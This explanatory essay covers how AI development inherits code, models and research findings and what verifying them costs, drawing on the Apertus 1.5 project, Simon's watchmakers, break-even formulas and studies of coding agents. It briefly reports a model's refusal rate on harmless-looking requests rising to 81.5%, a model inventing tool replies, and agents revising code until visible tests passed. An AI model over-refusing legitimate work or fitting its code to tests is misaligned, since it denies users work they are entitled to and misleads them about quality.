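# How AI progress builds on earlier code, designs and models, and what it costs to verify them

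## What AI development inherits from earlier work, and why it has to be verified

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers build most new systems out of older ones. A team making a language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a sequence continues, inherits other people's software, the results of training an older model, methods from published papers, and the tests it will use to judge the new model. These inherited components save work but also bring faults, so the team has to verify that each one does what it should. Verification ranges from a test that runs in seconds to a mathematical proof that takes years. How fast AI progress compounds depends on how much work inheritance saves compared with how much verification requires.

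### One model, from start to release

Apertus 1.5, a pair of models from Switzerland, is a convenient case because its makers publish almost everything that went into it, so an outsider can trace its parts to their origins. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents each stage. The larger model trails the strongest openly available models on most measures, so it doesn't show what the leading laboratories can do.

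The team started from the finished weights of the first generation, Apertus 1.0. Weights are the numbers that determine a neural network's output for a given input, and training adjusts them in many small steps. The smaller Apertus model has eight billion weights and the larger has 70 billion. Apertus 1.0 had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team trained the small model on roughly 4 trillion more and the large one on roughly 2 trillion more, this time including images and sound. Xu and colleagues put the energy for these runs at about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 5 for training the first generation from scratch. The saving is less clear for the project as a whole, which received computing time worth some 5 gigawatt-hours because it also included trial runs, later training stages and evaluation. Counting such work for the first generation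 would raise its total too.

The team forked its training code from Megatron-LM, an existing library that spreads the training of a large model over many processors, meaning that it copied the library and developed the copy separately. To process images, the team reused Emu3.5, a trained converter that turns a picture into a string of codes. On 350 sample images, Emu3.5 needed about 2,080 codes per picture, compared with 8,372 for its predecessor, but it blurred fine detail, especially lettering. The team accepted that loss, and Apertus still trails other open models at reading text in images, probably because of the coarser codes.

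The model's training also used published findings, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and a method that keeps the model from memorizing its training text word for word. The order for introducing images came from a controlled study on a different, smaller model.

The Apertus team then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. Many of the 3.7 million text examples came from other models. Training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. For mathematics and instruction following, the team had four outside models write out their reasoning and kept the verified results. The tests were also largely reused. The team expanded the 27 benchmarks used for Apertus 1.0 into a suite of about 50 tasks and ran them on adapted copies of existing evaluation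 software.

A month before release, 15 outside organizations tried the models, and one of them traced a fault that internal testing had missed. After writing a complete request to an external tool, the large model would keep writing and make up the tool's reply. The released models still have another fault, which is that they sometimes name a different company as their maker. Apertus 1.0 did not do this. The team found no other company's identity in its fine-tuning data, and suspects that the models picked up the fault in a subtler way from text that other models wrote.

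### Cumulative and recursive improvement

This kind of reuse produces cumulative improvement, in which the products of earlier work reduce the work needed for later, harder achievements. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of NumPy, a numerical library for Python. NumPy has a function that solves systems of linear equations using routines from another library, LAPACK. The computer still does the arithmetic, but programmers can call the function instead of writing the procedure again. Reusing the function in this way does not make NumPy better at producing its own successor.

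Recursive improvement requires building on earlier work. A coding agent, for example, is a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that lets the model read and edit files, run commands and check results. If a laboratory uses the agent to help build its successor, and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, that is one recursive gain. Sunehag defines these ideas formally and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a sequence of systems in which such gains continue.

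A model can help to make its successor without reducing the work that later improvements take. The Apertus team trained a preliminary version of its small model and had it attempt each of a large set of problems eight times. The team then added the problems it never solved to the final training data, with worked reasoning. This does not show whether the next Apertus will take less work to improve because of Apertus 1.5. Faster progress would not show that either. Developers and coding agents, which now write most of the code at some laboratories, made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before. As Sunehag points out, progress can accelerate through sheer volume of effort even while each comparable advance takes more total work than the last.

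### Four ways to verify a component

Testing means running a component on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. It takes few resources and is easy to repeat; every Apertus release candidate, for example, goes through about 65 automatic checks. But a passed test covers only the inputs it used. Programmers widen the coverage by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs, but this still misses some faults. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes a project in which the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem found faults that ordinary testing had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

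A test can also be unsound, meaning that a component can pass it without meeting the real goal. A benchmark becomes unsound once its questions leak into the training data, so the Apertus team compared its fine-tuning examples with 595 benchmarks and removed the matches.

Reviewers read a component or its output with the component's purpose in mind, and they can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. In one image collection that the Apertus team reused, some captions contained fragments of the instructions given to the model that wrote them. Automatic checks missed the fragments, but inspection of the new model's output revealed them. The expert time needed for review grows in proportion to the amount of material, so reviewers sample. When software flagged 9,114 examples in one dataset as possible copies of benchmark questions, the team read 100 of them and estimated that 71% were genuine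 copies. Models can also act as reviewers, and Xu and colleagues used several, but these models are inherited components too and have to be verified themselves.

Replication is repeating work to check its result. Before the Apertus team adopts a benchmark, it tries to reproduce the published scores of openly released models. If it cannot, it leaves that benchmark out of its reported results. A successful replication shows that a result does not depend on one group's set-up. Replication can take as many resources as the original work. Repeating the pretraining of Apertus 1.0 in full would take another 5 gigawatt-hours. A small-scale repeat takes far fewer resources but can give misleading results. Small trials had favored doubling the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights, in the eight-billion-weight model. The advantage did not carry over to the full run,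 which was one of two reasons the team discarded its first attempt.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Someone writes the specification and the proof, and a separate program called a proof checker checks every step. The conclusion holds for every input that the specification covers, including those nobody would have tried. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work well because the checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects an invalid proof however plausible it looks.

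Formal verification has traditionally taken a lot of work. *seL4* is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts its verification at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. AI has reduced the work required. In the project with Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude converted existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that, under stated conditions, 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash. РБК-Украина reports that the proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a modeled version of Linux.

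No checker can determine whether a specification matches what people wanted. Succinct, a cryptography company, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of its human labor went into the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, reviewers can have to audit a thousand lines, but they still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

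### Why verification can cost more than production

Making a component requires finding only one version that works, but verifying it means ruling out the ways it might be wrong. The number of those ways has little to do with how long the component took to make. *seL4* needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of program. When AI speeds up production and people still do the checking, the gap between the work of making and the work of verifying grows, because a model can write code much faster than anyone can read it.

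In mathematics, the work of verifying a proof depends heavily on whether people or computers check it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months of painstaking work to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Anthropic has since had an internal model rewrite the argument in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The model produced 13 million lines in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. No mathematician will read all of them, and nobody has to in order to rely on the theorem, because a computer can check the proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a multi-year effort toward the same goal, judged such machine-made proofs robust enough to build on.

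Understanding a proof can take longer than checking it by computer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is contained in 17 million lines of Lean code. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Kontorovich thought that a proof that satisfied the computer would very probably satisfy him too, but he still had to work through it. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said that assessing one takes time. Other researchers will also want the ideas in the proof, which someone must first extract from the code.

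### The two watchmakers

Simon (1962) makes the classic argument for building from trusted parts in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one run, and if he puts it down unfinished to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes sub-assemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, for a total of 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies per watch.

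If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 at each part, Tempus has a probability of 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 4 in 100,000, of placing all 1,000 parts undisturbed. Hora completes a ten-part assembly with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. Simon estimates that Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts for each success and loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption, while Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete. Tempus therefore takes roughly 20,000 × 20 / 111 times as long, which Simon rounds to 4,000. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 2.3 million part placements for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000. By either figure Tempus is too slow to keep his shop, while interruptions add only about 6% to Hora's work.

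Simon warned against taking the figure seriously, but he applied the idea to problem solving, where a partial result that people can recognize as progress serves as a stable sub-assembly. His example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search takes some 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500, because the searcher can leave a finished dial alone. The click is a quick, reliable test of one part. When developers have such tests, they can leave each verified result alone while they work on the next, so progress accumulates.

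The economist W. Brian Arthur has described technology as a whole in a similar way. In his account, every technology consists of simpler ones, and new technologies arise by combining existing ones. The number of possible combinations therefore grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most of those pairs are presumably useless, and finding the ones that work again requires verification.

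The first difference between software and the parable is that a faulty program often keeps running, whereas Tempus can see his watch lying in pieces. The other reason for scrapping that first Apertus run was that the launch scripts had found only part of a scattered collection of data, so the model was training without its mathematics, its code and its best English text. The run didn't crash, and the measure of how well the model predicted text eventually recovered, but the test scores did not. Faults also become more likely as the number of parts grows. If each of Hora's 111 assemblies had an independent 1% chance of a hidden fault, only about a third of his watches would work; at 0.1%, about 90% would.

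Copying also makes verification more worthwhile. Hora must build every sub-assembly from scratch, but a single program can serve millions of users, who share the benefit of its verification and the damage from its faults. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale formal verification. CompCert is a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, so one proof about it benefits every program it compiles. Shared software still needs maintenance, because the systems it runs on change. During the Apertus project, an update to the supercomputer's system software stopped jobs from connecting across machines, and engineers had to rework the environment in which the training code ran.

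Simon's account of complex systems fits trained models least well. He held that the parts of many complex systems interact only weakly, so each can settle almost independently of the rest. A model's weights are not separated in this way. When the Apertus team tried to transfer what the small model had learned about image and sound codes to the large one, training became unstable. A later stage that taught the models to give answers people prefer raised most scores but lowered the score for locating objects in pictures by about 17 points. Over the same final stages of training, the small model's refusal rate on a set of requests that merely resemble harmful ones rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, though only some of those requests warranted refusal. A team that fine-tunes a model after verifying it therefore has to verify it again.

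## Deciding whether to reuse, rebuild or replace a component

A team with an inherited component can keep it, write its own version or switch to a different one. When people wrote all code by hand, keeping the component was usually the obvious choice, because a free library could save weeks of programming. A coding agent can now write some libraries in about an hour, so the decision depends more on what it takes to verify a component, maintain it and change whatever relies on it.

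### What a component saves

Sunehag values a component by comparing the work that a task takes without it and with it:

saving = least work without the component − least work with it

To measure how much a component saves, the cases with and without it must be otherwise identical. For a chess engine's opening book (a store of moves analyzed in advance), this means removing the book while keeping the engine, the position and the required quality of play the same. The saving does not include the effort of compiling the book. That effort matters to a team deciding whether to compile one, but a team that already has the book can ignore it.

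How much a component saves depends on what else is available. An opening book saves nothing if the person asking also supplies the best move. The saving from two components together can also differ from the sum of their separate savings. In one of Sunehag's examples, a system keeps a word both in shared storage and in a worker's memory. If it loses one copy, it only has to copy the word back from the other, but if it loses both, it cannot do the task. Valuing the copies one at a time would therefore suggest that neither is worth much.

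A fair comparison of language models also has to measure the work needed to reach the same reliability, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 40% per attempt, and a checker recognizes a correct answer. For a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, the model needs 22 attempts before training and 5 after. For a 99% chance, it needs 44 before and 10 after. Training saves 17 attempts in the first case and 34 in the second, so its value depends on how reliable the result has to be.

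### How savings accumulate

Sunehag calls his exact version of cumulative improvement "cumulative deepening". It requires that each achievement take more work to produce from scratch than the last, and that inherited products save work at every stage.

His simplest example uses parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. The string grows one digit at a time, and a machine has to report the parity after each addition. If the machine starts over each time, it takes *n* + 1 steps, *n* to read the digits and one to recognize the end of the string and report. If it has kept the previous parity and its place in the string, it takes two steps, one to read the new digit and one to report.

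Over *N* tasks, the machine that keeps its results takes 2*N* steps. The machine that starts over takes 2 + 3 + … + (*N* + 1) steps, or *N*(*N* + 3)/2. For 100 tasks the totals are 200 and 5,150, and for 1,000 tasks they are 2,000 and 501,500. Both conditions hold, because each task takes more steps than the last when started from scratch, and reusing the earlier result saves *n* − 1 steps on the *n*th task.

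The machine has to store its position in the string as well as the parity. If it had to go back along the string to find the new digit, it would lose most of the work it had saved. Programmers have the same problem with a large codebase, because they have to find a function before they can reuse it.

Each parity task takes two steps because the saving from reuse grows exactly as fast as the difficulty. This isn't guaranteed in research. If difficulty grows faster, each new result takes more work than the last, even though it builds on earlier ones.

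The example also assumes that the stored parity is correct. If the machine stores one wrong value, every later answer will be wrong. It could recompute the parity from scratch after each task, but that would take more steps than never storing anything. Recomputing after every tenth task would add 560 steps over 100 tasks, for a total of 760, and would catch an error within ten tasks. Most of the saving remains if the machine checks the stored value less often than it reuses it.

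### The break-even rule

A saving on each task does not settle whether a component is worth having, because someone has to make it and maintain it. Sunehag therefore compares complete plans over a number of future tasks, *H*. Suppose a component saves *S* hours on each task, needs *U* hours of upkeep per task and costs *C* hours to make or obtain. It pays for itself once

*H* × (*S* − *U*) > *C*

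If upkeep is as large as the saving, the team never recovers its initial investment, however long it keeps the component. If the component replaces one already in use, the team also has to count migration, the work of moving everything that relied on the old one.

Sunehag includes the tests that a team runs while making a component in the cost of acquiring it. When AI makes writing cheap, it helps to count verification separately. Let *V* be the work of verifying the component for the first time, *R* the work of verifying it again as it and its surroundings change, averaged per task, and *M* the migration work. The rule becomes

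*H* × (*S* − *U* − *R*) > *C* + *V* + *M*

An agent that writes code faster reduces *C*, but it doesn't change *V* or *R* unless it also makes verification easier. *R* can be large for a trained model, which needs verifying again after each round of fine-tuning.

How often a team uses the component also matters. Sunehag considers one that is used less and less often, saving a unit of work on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on but nothing on the rest. If the unit is an hour, the component saves only 10 hours over 1,000 tasks. Upkeep of 1.2 minutes per task would take 20 hours.

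A team can also stop maintaining a component and restore it when something breaks. Maintenance is the better choice when it takes less time than the chance of failure multiplied by the recovery time. If a component has a 5% chance of failing each year and takes 50 hours to rebuild and verify, preventing the failure is worth up to 2.5 hours of work a year. If an agent reduces those 50 hours to 11, prevention is worth only about half an hour a year.

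### An example in hours

Suppose a team needs a small library. Writing one would take 40 hours, verifying it 10 hours, and maintaining it 1 hour a year. Adopting an existing library would take 8 hours to verify and 2 hours a year to keep up to date. After *t* years, the team would have spent 50 + *t* hours on its own library or 8 + 2*t* hours on the existing one. The totals are equal after 42 years, which is longer than most software lasts.

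Now suppose AI cuts the writing to 1 hour. The team's own library then takes 11 + *t* hours, and reuse takes less total time for only the first 3 years. If other users have already verified the existing library and published results that the team can rely on, vetting might also fall to 1 hour. Reuse then takes less total time for the first 10 years.

| Case | Own library | Inherited library | Reuse is cheaper for |
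|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 50 hours, then 1 a year | 8 hours, then 2 a year | 42 years |
| AI writes the code in 1 hour | 11 hours, then 1 a year | 8 hours, then 2 a year | 3 years |
| AI writes the code, and others have verified the library | 11 hours, then 1 a year | 1 hour, then 2 a year | 10 years |

The inherited library takes an hour a year more to maintain, so each hour saved at the start moves the break-even point by one year. Once writing takes only an hour, the choice depends on verification time. If vetting the inherited library still took 8 hours, the team's own library would require less total time from the first day if AI also cut its verification from 10 hours to less than 7.

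The result is just as sensitive to upkeep. If the team's own library needs 2 hours of upkeep a year instead of 1, it takes 11 + 2*t* hours over *t* years, while reuse takes 8 + 2*t*, so reuse always takes 3 hours less. A team that estimates only the writing time can easily make the wrong choice.

### Replacing a component that others rely on

Installing a new component often takes little work, but other programs may depend on the old one's exact behavior. Sunehag distinguishes a direct switch, which only installs the new component, from a switch that also preserves the answers other programs rely on.

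Suppose other programs rely on the old component for 10,000 yes-or-no answers that follow no pattern. Installing a different design takes the same small amount of work however many answers there are. But to preserve the answers, the team has to write all 10,000 into the new component, and a million answers would take 100 times as much work. Two designs may be equally easy to adopt at first, but one becomes harder to replace as more programs come to rely on it.

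An adapter can sometimes avoid this. If the old store of answers stays accessible, a short piece of code can look them up there for the new component, though someone must then maintain the old store. If the answers follow a pattern, a short program might generate them instead, but it may run too slowly for the programs that use them. Sunehag proves that for some tables, a short program can generate the answers, but any replacement that answers each query in time without the old store must itself store at least about half as many bits as there are answers.

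This kind of dependence is common in scientific software. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two packages for analyzing single cells that stopped running after new versions of NumPy and two machine-learning libraries, TensorFlow and Keras, removed functions the packages called. The packages needed repair even though their own code had not changed.

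Agents can now do much of that repair. Liu and colleagues gave them ten tasks in which scientific software no longer ran, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed each task at least once. The hardest task was getting the 2019 version of PyMOL, a program for displaying molecules, to run under a current version of Python. Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of six recorded runs. So AI can reduce the work of migrating code as well as writing it.

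Verification was harder to get right. While building and auditing these tasks and a second set, Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in the programs that graded the agents' work. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. A team that relies on automatic checks to approve a replacement has to allow time to find faults in the checks.

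### Replacing open-source packages with generated code

Open-source code, which anyone may use and modify, makes up 70% to 90% of modern software, according to a Linux Foundation estimate cited by Singla and Davis (2026). In 2024 the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion. Without reuse, they estimated, every company that used it would have had to write its own, at a total cost of about $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,000 times as much. The economists priced the work at programmers' wages, so their estimates apply to a time when people wrote the code.

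Writing code is now much cheaper. In the second set of tasks from Liu and colleagues, agents built the core functions of thirteen engineering and business programs from public specifications. Claude Opus 5 met the pass criteria on all thirteen for $76, although a program that only evaluated formulas printed in the specification could also have passed the fluid dynamics test without being a real solver.

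Singla and Davis tested whether an agent could replace packages inside working projects. They chose nine JavaScript and TypeScript packages, ranging from nanoid, which generates identifiers, to lodash, a large collection of general-purpose functions. For each package they found 20 projects that used it, giving 180 pairs of project and package. The agent, running on Claude Opus, found where each project used the package and wrote local code to cover only those uses. It then removed the package and worked through any tests that failed.

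After the replacements, the projects passed 64,477 of the 64,634 tests and other automatic checks they had passed before, or 99.8%. In 166 of the 180 pairs, every check still passed. Lodash was the hardest package to replace. It accounted for 104 of the 157 failed checks, and 16 of its 20 projects still passed every check. The replacements offered 93% fewer functions to the rest of the program, because most projects used only a small part of each package.

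For someone deciding about a single package, the 92% share of perfect pairs is more useful than the 99.8% figure, because one broken function can stop a program. If each replacement has a 92% chance of passing every check, and failures are independent, a project that replaces ten packages has about a 44% chance of avoiding any failure.

Passing every check also does not show that a replacement is equivalent to the original, since the projects' own tests covered only some of its behavior. In principle, a program can pass any finite set of tests by storing the answers and returning nonsense for everything else. In practice, the agent sometimes failed to reproduce the rules of semver, a package that compares version numbers, for prerelease versions such as 2.0.0-beta, which comes before 2.0.0. The same faulty code could have passed in a project whose tests contained no prerelease versions.

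The agent could also see the tests and keep revising until they passed. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), Sas, Mitrović and colleagues held some tests back when they had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries. The agent received a description of each library's purpose, a list of required functions and the remaining tests. The rebuilt libraries passed 34% of the tests the agent had not seen. Adding documents that described the requirements and architecture raised this to 36%, which was not a significant difference. The hidden tests alone don't explain the gap from 99.8%, because rebuilding a whole library is a much bigger job than rebuilding the few functions one project uses. The gap is still a reason to hold back some tests when judging generated code.

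Singla and Davis argue that local replacement requires stronger evidence than ordinary reuse. A project that depends on a package can rely on weak tests of it, because the package itself defines the correct behavior. Once the project removes the package, only the project's own tests remain to define that behavior. Singla and Davis suggest differential testing, in which a developer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. The best time to do this is before removing the old version.

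A local copy also misses later improvements to the original. The maintainers of a popular package fix security faults and clarify edge cases, and projects that use it receive those changes as updates. A project with its own copy has to watch for these changes and decide which ones matter. This adds to upkeep, which made reuse the better choice again in the example in hours. However, attacks on software packages mean that outside code now needs more checking before it can be trusted, which is one reason Singla and Davis expect local replacement to spread. They recommend it for small, stable and well-tested uses, with a person reviewing the result.

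In *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026) argue more generally that "reuse of what was expensive to validate, not of what was expensive to write" will survive once code is easy to produce. By this rule, a formally verified compiler such as CompCert would be worth keeping even if an agent could write another compiler in a day, because the new one would lack the proof. The results for nanoid and lodash also fit the rule. The agent replaced nanoid perfectly in all 20 projects, while lodash has many subtle behaviors that its maintainers and users have tested over the years.

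The rule is an interpretation of one developer's experience, though, and Weber and colleagues did not measure the savings from reuse. The developer built an application for grading exams in three working days without writing any code by hand. Four features passed the full set of tests and then failed in use. One produced empty output because the language model's response was too long and was cut off. The tests could not catch this because they used a stand-in for the model. A more serious fault made edits to one exam appear in another, and several hundred tests missed it before the developer noticed it on the screen. She was also the application's user and an expert in its subject, so judging the results took her less effort than it would take most teams. Even so, judging them limited her progress more than writing the code did.

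### Whether coding agents reuse what is already there

Inherited code saves no work if the agent writes the same thing again. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens, using 75 chains of programming tasks built on five Python libraries. Each chain had five requests, and code from one request stayed in the project for the next. The agent started each request in a new session, but it was given a list of the functions it had written earlier and encouraged to use them. Across four models and two harnesses, there were 3,000 requests.

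The agents opened nearly all of their own relevant code at every stage, but they used less of it as the project grew. On the second request they called 83.9% of their earlier functions that the reference solution used, and on the fifth they called 69.1%. They also read less of the original library, opening 83.6% of the relevant functions on the first request and 35.4% on the last.

Ma and colleagues counted a function as duplicated if the agent bypassed it but called at least 80% of the functions it depends on. Duplicates appeared in 13.8% of chains after the first request and in 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The share of chains with duplicates can only rise, because a chain with one duplicate stays in the count from then on. If agents had produced duplicates in 13.8% of chains at every request, independently each time, about 52% of chains would have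 contained one after the fifth, so the result is consistent with a steady rate of duplication. The fall in agents' reuse of their own functions is better evidence that their habits got worse over time.

In a comparison that Ma and colleagues ran only with Qwen3.7-plus, the agent reused 30% of its earlier functions when the request didn't mention them and 68% when the request included a short list of what each function did. When the request included the complete source code instead, the agent reused only 29%, and by the fifth request 95% of chains contained a duplicate. Part of the difference may be because the request with the list also encouraged reuse, while the one with the source code did not. But with the list, the agent explored less of the original library and reused less of that code.

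These results may not extend to other programming languages or longer projects, and the four models did not include the strongest available. The best of them, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, left duplicates in 25% to 33% of its chains, compared with 51% to 69% for the others.

Agents duplicate code in real projects too. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting) from agents and human developers. The agents' pull requests contained more code that did the same thing as an existing function but was written differently. Reviewers nevertheless responded less negatively to the agents' work. Plausible code may be harder to criticize, and a reviewer who reads only the proposed change will not see that the function already exists elsewhere.

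Duplicated code causes trouble when it has to change. In the exam-grading application that Weber and colleagues describe, each screen had its own copy of the scoring rules. The developer had proposed putting the rules in one place, but she dropped the idea when the coding assistant advised that it was too elaborate. After she added a second way of grading that afternoon, the copies no longer matched, and about 15 screens showed wrong or empty results without warning.

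### Whether inherited complexity slows later work

Programmers call this kind of problem technical debt, by analogy with borrowing, because a shortcut saves time now but creates extra work later. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) defines it as the buildup of poor decisions about code, design or documentation that lead to more rework and review. In the break-even rule, technical debt is upkeep that grows with time.

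The most detailed evidence comes from projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study compared changes in each group over time so that lasting differences between projects and trends that affected all of them would not distort the results.

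In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity, a measure of how tangled a program's logic is, rose by about 42%, and the number of warnings from software that looks for likely faults without running the code rose by about 30%. Both stayed high. Larger programs explain some of these increases, but He and colleagues found that adopters' code was still about 9% more complex than that of similar projects after allowing for size.

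He and colleagues then estimated how complexity and warnings affected the following month's work. With other factors held constant, projects with more of either added fewer lines of code. That supports the idea that technical debt slows later development, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a team that spends a month simplifying its program may add very few. The agents of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's, and the researchers could not tell how heavily each project used Cursor.

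The share of duplicated lines rose by 7% in this study, which was not statistically significant. This does not necessarily conflict with the evidence that agents repeat existing functions, because a count of matching lines can miss a function that an agent has rewritten with different code. Ma and colleagues and *More Code, Less Reuse* looked for such rewritten functions.

Later agents did not clearly avoid the problem. According to *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), they brought lasting gains in speed only to projects with no visible earlier use of AI tools. Complexity and warnings increased even in projects that sped up only slightly or slowed down. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of 137 practitioners, 68.6% saw a risk to the overall design of their software and 47.4% reported less thorough code review. One described submitting AI-generated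 code without review because of a deadline. The survey collected opinions about risk and did not measure how much time developers lose to the debt.

AI can also help reduce technical debt. Weber and colleagues argue that it has made such debt easy to take on but not to service, yet their own case is more encouraging. The developer moved the main scoring rules, which had been scattered, into one place on the night the screens failed, although a later review found more to clean up. She and the assistant also split a 2,434-line file into seven modules over several sessions. The assistant had no memory between sessions, so each began with a note on the remaining work and a set of 492 tests it could rerun. Without those tests, she would have had to check the program's behavior by hand after every change.

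## Testing whether published improvements hold and add up

AI developers build on research findings as well as code. When a paper reports that a change makes training 10% faster, other teams can copy the change. A team that copies ten such changes might hope to train 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6, times as fast. If only five work and the rest do nothing, it will train 1.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.6, times as fast. If the other five each slow training by 3%, that falls to about 1.4 times.

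A team can't tell from the papers which five to keep. It has to test the changes separately and together, and each kind of test rules out a different explanation for a reported gain.

### From a reported gain to a usable one

The cheapest test is to rerun the original code on the original data. If the result matches the published one, that rules out a misreported number or a paper that misdescribes its own code. Repeating the run with several random seeds, which change the model's starting weights, makes it less likely that the result was luck. But if the code has a bug, it will give the same wrong answer every time.

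A reported gain can also come from a weak baseline, the version without the change. Researchers have a reason to spend more time choosing settings for their own method than for the one they hope to beat. They can correct for this by retuning the baseline with equal care. In a post that Backlist republished, a researcher describes doing this for Muon, an optimizer from 2024. Better settings alone reduced the training steps Muon needed to reach its target from 3,325 to 3,250.

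Many new methods bundle several changes. To find out which ones matter, researchers use ablation, which means removing one change at a time and training again. This exposes changes that contribute nothing, but it can mislead when two changes do the same job. Removing either one makes no difference, so both look useless, although removing both would hurt performance. The only complete test is to try every combination. For ten changes, that takes 1,024 training runs, while ablation takes eleven, one without each change and one with all ten.

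Testing at a larger scale rules out gains that exist only in small models. Researchers try most ideas on small models because the runs take less compute, but the Apertus team's doubled learning rate shows the risk of relying on these tests. Some gains shrink as models grow, and others appear only at one size because they depend on settings that suit that size. Some changes instead help more at larger scale, so a small test can also reject a good idea.

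The last step is to combine the change with everything else the team uses. Two changes that each make training 10% faster will together make it 21% faster if they act independently. If both remove the same waste, the second adds nothing. A change can also help only when another is present, or the two can conflict. Statisticians call these dependencies interactions.

The speedup from the optimizer Muon, for example, depends on the model being trained. When contributors to a public training contest first adopted Muon, training time fell from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speedup of 1.26 times. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that separates the contest's accumulated changes so people can test them individually, compared two carefully tuned models of a more modern design. Training took 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam, the older optimizer, and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a speedup of 1.68 times.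 Contributors had improved Muon in the meantime, so the newer design may explain only part of the difference between the two speedups.

### Published claims under test

In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested many published modifications to the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. They put them all into one codebase and compared them on the same tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase, so some of the original gains probably depended on details of the surrounding code.

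Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tested optimizers in a similar way in 2025. Published papers had claimed that various alternatives trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. Wen's team compared ten optimizers at four model sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, and tuned each optimizer's settings separately. The best alternatives, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at the smallest size but only 1.1 times as fast at the largest. Weak baselines and tests at too small a scale had both inflated the earlier claims, as the team had suspected.

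Small tests can also miss most of the gains from new methods. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for algorithmic progress, the improvement in what a given amount of computation achieves. An earlier estimate had put it at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations of the period's main innovations in small models and could explain a factor of less than 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as computation grows, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers. Including these changes brought the total they could explain to a factor of about 6,930.

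The size of an improvement depends on the scale at which it is measured. A forecast that multiplies together gains from small experiments may be too high for optimizers and far too low for a change like the Transformer.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

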